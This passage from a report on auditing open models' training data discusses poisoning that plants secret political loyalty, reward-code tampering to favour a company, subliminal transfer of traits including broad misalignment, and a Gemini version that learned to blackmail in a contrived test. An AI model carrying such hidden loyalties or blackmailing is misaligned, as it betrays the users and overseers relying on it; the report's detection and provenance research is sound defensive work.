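Each rate is based on 30 answers, so 17% is five answers. An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But one ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so the auditors could not treat such answers as proof.

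The training data revealed much more. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each of three datasets and rated how concerning the conversations were.

| Share of the dataset that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns show how many alarms were correct, not how much of the poison the reader found. Random samples of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones on average, so the reader probably gave the top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations.

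Even so, one correctly flagged conversation would name the politician and show which users set off the behaviour. The auditors could then compare the model's answers about that politician with its answers about others. In such a comparison, the fixed prompts brought out loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

If only 0.25% of the conversations were poisoned, a sample of 100 would usually contain none. Reading all of a 100,000-example set would cost about $130 at Goodfire's price, so there is little reason to sample. Subtler poisoning is a harder problem. The poisoned conversations here openly encouraged extreme acts, but Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that even a full reading would miss entirely.

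### How much an advantage is open data?

Published data is close to a decisive advantage in finding influence that a reader can recognise. With access to the data, the loyalty audit went from detecting nothing to raising correct alarms, even though the questions put to the model were no better. Ai2 argues more broadly from Goodfire's work that because the data, checkpoints and training recipes were all public, the researchers could change one part of the process and measure the effect against the official models. Publication also lets people search the same corpus again with better tools, which may find planted text that earlier searches missed.

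A search may still miss harm, because it may not be visible in any single document. The experiments with flawed code and with German answers showed that an example's effect can depend on what the user asked for or on the other data in the set. Models can also pass on traits through text that looks innocuous. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that filters have approved. An attacker can also test text on the public search tools before planting it.

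A published corpus is still worth searching, even though no search can certify it as clean. Because the corpus is public, an attacker has to hide the influence across many innocent-looking texts, which takes more skill than writing 250 crude ones. Searching helps most with post-training sets, which a model can read in full for a few hundred dollars. In a pretraining corpus, false alarms would far outnumber the correct ones unless the verifier already had something specific to look for.

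If the unwanted behaviour is known, a verifier can also trace it without recognising the responsible examples, by leaving out one source of data at a time, retraining, and checking whether the behaviour weakens. In Goodfire's OLMo 2 study, 20 language models had written the responses in the preference data. Leaving out responses from the four that contributed most to the problem cut harmful answers by 84%, more than removing or relabelling individual pairs did.

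## Tracing post-training data and the models that wrote it

In that study, knowing which models had written the responses was more useful than knowing which responses were bad. It is often harder to establish which model wrote a response than where pretraining text came from. A web page usually has an address, so a verifier can compare the page with the copy in the corpus. A response that a model wrote for a fine-tuning set may exist nowhere else, and the same model will usually word it differently if asked again.

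Each kind of post-training is difficult to trace for a different reason. An instruction example may combine a person's question with a teacher model's answer, which a second model selected. A preference pair can include responses from two people or models and a ranking from a third. Reinforcement learning produces new text as it runs, and merging models changes the weights without using any text.

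The recipes have also become more complicated. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, contrasts the three stages behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 with the 2026 practice of training many specialist models and using them as teachers for a single final model. DeepSeek's V4 is one example. Someone checking the final model's training data would need the history of every specialist, although users download only the final model.

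### Training without a fixed corpus

One of Olmo 3's developers explains in *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* that fine-tuning a coding model requires problems paired with solutions, while reinforcement learning requires problems paired with tests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so the only data to disclose are the problems and tests.

The declared data can be a tiny part of what a model is trained on. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a model the company built from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with only 1,200 tasks, using 144 GPUs for 18 days. Each attempt at a task could use up to a million tokens, so attempting every task once could produce up to 1.2 billion tokens, and reinforcement learning normally makes many attempts at each. Sometimes the trainer can't list the tasks beforehand. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated coding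 tasks during training and adjusted them to what the current version of their model could only just solve.

Saving all this text would still not be enough, because what the model learns from an answer depends on its reward. In GRPO, the algorithm that Ai2 adapted for Olmo 3, the model answers each task several times, and the software compares each reward r with the others in the group:

A = (r − mean(r)) / sd(r)

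Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If two of eight answers pass the tests and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing answer gets A = 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If someone then changes the reward code so that failing answers also earn 1 when they praise a certain company, and one of the six does, its A rises from −0.58 to 1.29. The tasks and answers are the same in both cases, so a verifier who read only those would miss the change.

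A usable record therefore has to cover more than text.

| What to save | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every task, with the software environment it runs in | Read the tasks and run them again |
| The reward code and every change to it | Score the saved answers again and look for rewards unrelated to the task |
| Each judge model's weights and instructions | Repeat its scores |
| All sampled answers, including any the trainer discarded | Read what the model learned from and repeat an update |
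| The version of the weights that wrote each part of an answer | Check that the model could have written it |

The last item guards against a trainer passing off a prepared text as the model's own. A verifier with the right weights can calculate how probable each token was, and a planted passage should usually be much less probable than a sampled one. But the software for Olmo 3 could update the weights partway through an answer, so different parts of one answer may come from different versions of the model.

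Judge models are a growing part of this record because, according to Lambert, trainers rely heavily on them for tasks without checkable answers. If the trainer rents a judge from a company that later withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the scores.

Storing sampled attempts from training is easier than it looks. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI covering a million sampled attempts from one day of a production run. If each attempt were a million tokens long, at 4 bytes per token, they would need 4 terabytes in total, less than a third of the space Open-1B's checkpoints take up.

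### Why so few tasks are public

Little of this material is available to community projects. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) explains that pretraining could draw on documents people had been putting online for decades, whereas reinforcement learning needs tasks. Hall, who writes for Open Athena, one of the organisations behind Marin, lists four parts of a task: a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader that judges the result.

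Software development comes closest to supplying all four, since programmers already save old versions of their code, describe the problems they are fixing and write tests. Even so, most of the raw material is unusable. The makers of SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, started with these numbers:

1. They collected a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects.
2. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and changed a test.
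3. About 80% of those would not run properly, often because nobody could rebuild the software as it had been at the time. This left 2,294 tasks.

OpenAI then hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were broken too.

A faulty grader is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a published task may stop working after a few years because a package it depends on has disappeared. Hall explains why public reinforcement learning data is scarce, but there seems to be no good estimate of what share of the data is public. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) agrees that very little high-quality data is public and adds that other new AI labs have bought closed datasets from brokers.

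### Snowball's family tree

Feuer was describing how Marin post-trained Snowball, which the project released in October 2026. Snowball has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. The team made over 100 post-trained versions and tracked the data, code, experiments and design decisions for each. The lineage graph of the released version, v0.1, has 14 models and 15 connections. With more connections than models, at least one model must have two or more parents.

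The connections represent four techniques: fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, merging, and final-token preference optimization, which adjusts the model's choice of a single token at a given point. For a simplified branch that uses each technique once, and assuming that the saved material is complete, the checks would look like this:

| Step | What a verifier could recheck | What would remain open |
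|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Read the examples, repeat the training from the parent model and compare average behaviour | Whether the declared teacher wrote the answers, and whether the trainer added a few undeclared examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Run the tasks and reward code, and score any saved answers again | What the model learned from, if the team didn't save the answers |
| Final-token preference optimization | Read the preferred and rejected tokens and repeat the training | Small undeclared additions, as with fine-tuning |
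| Merging | Combine the parents' weights again and compare the result with the published file | How anyone trained the parents |

Merging is the easiest step to check, because it is a short calculation. For a simple average of two parents with a common ancestor, the new weights are

θ = θ₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂,

where θ₀ is the ancestor's weights and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that training made in each parent. Some merging methods also drop a random part of the changes, and then the verifier needs the random seed. The merged model has no training data of its own, so its declared data has to include everything used for both parents.

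The other three steps are harder because nobody prepared the run for exact replay, as was also the case with Marin's earlier models. A hundred planted examples could therefore go unnoticed. A lineage test based on model weights could confirm only that two models in the graph are related.

People also shaped Snowball by choosing which versions to build on. They compared versions in a tournament and kept those that were better overall, even though most were worse than their predecessors on some tests. With over 100 candidates, someone could favour a version with a particular slant without adding any training text. Marin's map at least includes the versions that nobody built on, which partly answers Orr's complaint that dataset makers document only the choices that worked.

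"The trainer" was an unusually loose group here, too. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and the Jülich Supercomputing Center made the first substantial contributions from outside Open Athena and Stanford University. According to Feuer, all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord, which is far more than most projects offer. But people can edit or delete chat messages, so anyone who expects to audit the model later should save and hash them now.

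### Which models wrote the data

Most of the text in popular open post-training sets now comes from other models. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) counted the rows in 27 widely used datasets released from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by the model that generated them. American models, mostly from OpenAI, produced 82% of the 2023 rows. Chinese models produced 98% of the 2025 rows, and datasets of worked reasoning were usually generated with DeepSeek-R1.

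The 98% depends heavily on one release, Nemotron, which NVIDIA, an American company, published. Without it, the Chinese share is 88%. If all of Nemotron's rows count as Chinese, these two percentages imply that it supplied about five sixths of the 2025 total:

0.02 / (1 − N) = 0.12, so N ≈ 0.83,

where N is Nemotron's share of the rows. Rounding in the published percentages means that N could be anywhere from about 78% to 88%. NVIDIA's dataset card is therefore the first one to read for anybody checking the count, since an error there would matter more than errors in all the others combined.

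The general shift also appears when counting datasets instead of rows, so it doesn't depend on Nemotron. Nine of the 11 datasets from 2025 used Chinese teacher models. Voronoi treats its totals as order-of-magnitude estimates because a row can be a single instruction in one dataset and a long chain of reasoning in another.

The count also gives a rough idea of how often dataset makers name the teacher. Voronoi marked a dataset "undisclosed" if its makers didn't name one, so the makers of at least nine of the 11 must have. But a verifier can't tell from a name such as "DeepSeek-R1" which saved version produced the text, what instructions it had or who was running it.

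For this purpose, how much of the data comes from a single teacher model matters more than which country that model comes from. If one model writes much of the reasoning data that everybody uses, any quirk in its output could spread to many other models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher can pass on a trait even when its text has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, summarise the basic experiment:

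1. Tell a model in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation, that it loves owls.
2. Have it write sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Code and worked mathematics also transmitted traits. In a more worrying version, teachers that had become broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

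The effect depends largely on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A short calculation shows why that might be. Let the student start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher have weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. For any text, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer changes its weights by

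s = η · JᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δ · s = η · |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not away from it. If the student has a different base, δ is no longer small and the argument fails. The calculation gives only the direction of the change and applies most directly to a teacher made by fine-tuning, since a system prompt leaves the weights alone.

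Evidence that traits transfer between different base models is mixed. In one experiment that did find transfer, words associated with the trait had survived the filtering, so a reader could have noticed them. A dataset written by DeepSeek-R1 is therefore not an obvious way for hidden traits to reach an Olmo model, for example. Hidden transfer is more plausible in a project whose own models write training text for their successors, or in one that trains several specialists from one base model and then uses them to teach the final model.

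Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could pass a trait from one model to another when the meaning of the prose was fixed. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words related to the animal. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For two animals, they also had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted the animal it was told to love.

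| Teacher's favourite | Increase after neutral sentences | Increase after insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points, not statistically significant | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

The increases are relative to students trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favourite. Those students showed no significant change in preference after training on the insulting sentences, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the result.

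Only two of the five effects were strong, and all five came from one small model with harmless preferences, so the results do not show that a dangerous trait would spread as easily. No person systematically checked how faithful the paraphrases were. But a verifier reading the dolphin dataset would have found thousands of accurate sentences about other subjects or, in the insulting version, thousands of sentences against dolphins.

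### Trying to filter the effect

Since reading the text doesn't help, a verifier might try data attribution, which doesn't rely on what the text means. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number sequences, using Llama, Qwen and Olmo 3 models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and three target animals for each model.

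They ranked the data by its estimated contribution, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the animal:

Q = (rate for top tenth − rate for bottom tenth) / (rate for all data − rate before training)

Q is near 1 for a good ranking and about 0 for a useless one. When the team ranked whole sequences, the results varied widely. The best method, EK-FAC, worked well with Qwen and a preference for dogs, where the top 30% of sequences were enough to produce the full effect. It was much less successful with elephants. On Olmo 3, every method was close to useless for every preference except the one for dogs.

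Ranking individual tokens worked better. EK-FAC reached a Q between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting, though the other two methods were often no better than chance. Most of the effect seems to come from "divergence tokens", where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. These made up about 10% of the tokens, and ignoring them during training usually suppressed much of the effect.

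Finding divergence tokens requires other versions of the teacher with different preferences, which a verifier will rarely have. Attribution still has to start from a known behaviour. Weckbecker and colleagues, for example, already knew to ask about dogs and elephants.

Preference data may offer even less to inspect. The team cites work in which traits passed through binary preference labels, which record only that one response was chosen over another. Even if people wrote every response, the trained model could still pick up something from the model that judged the responses.

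### Checking the teacher instead

Gisler and colleagues suggest that recording where the data came from and testing the teacher model directly may still work. A teacher's favourite animal is much easier to find by asking the model than by examining its paraphrases.

Some evidence from a large production model supports investigating the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied odd behaviours that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, while deleting the prompts and answers did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples were responsible, and subliminal learning is only one of seven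 explanations they consider.

The record needs to include more than the model's name. In the paraphrase experiment, the dolphin-loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with different system prompts, so a card listing "GPT-4.1 nano" would have been accurate for both datasets. A useful record would include the hash of the teacher's weights, its system prompt, every question, the sampling settings and the random seed. If the weights are public and the software gives reproducible results, as Gensyn's does, a verifier could regenerate a sample of the answers and check that they match exactly. If the teacher runs only on a company's servers, the verifier has to rely on the trainer's account.

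Public weights also allow closer tests of the teacher, such as one Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known planted behaviour, such as introducing errors when a user asks for spelling corrections. They then train one small adapter that makes all these copies describe their own planted behaviour when asked. A verifier could try the adapter on another model fine-tuned from the same base. Even if that model described nothing unusual, it might still have a hidden behaviour unlike any in the adapter's training.

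If the teacher is an open-weight model, the verifier can confirm which model wrote the data and question that model at length, but still can't read what it was trained on. Direct questions can easily miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions, as they did in the secret-loyalty audit. Even if the student's own training record is complete and accurate, the cause of its behaviour could lie in the teacher's unpublished data, or in the data of an earlier model that taught the teacher.

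A fully open teacher would narrow the gap, because a verifier could search its data too, but might not close it, since Ai2's fully open OLMo 2 itself learned from responses by 20 other models. Kim and colleagues avoided copying a larger model's answers by training their 4-billion-parameter coding model only with reinforcement learning, in about 1,500 software environments. A verifier would have no teacher's answers to trace, but would still have to check the base model and whatever generated the tasks.
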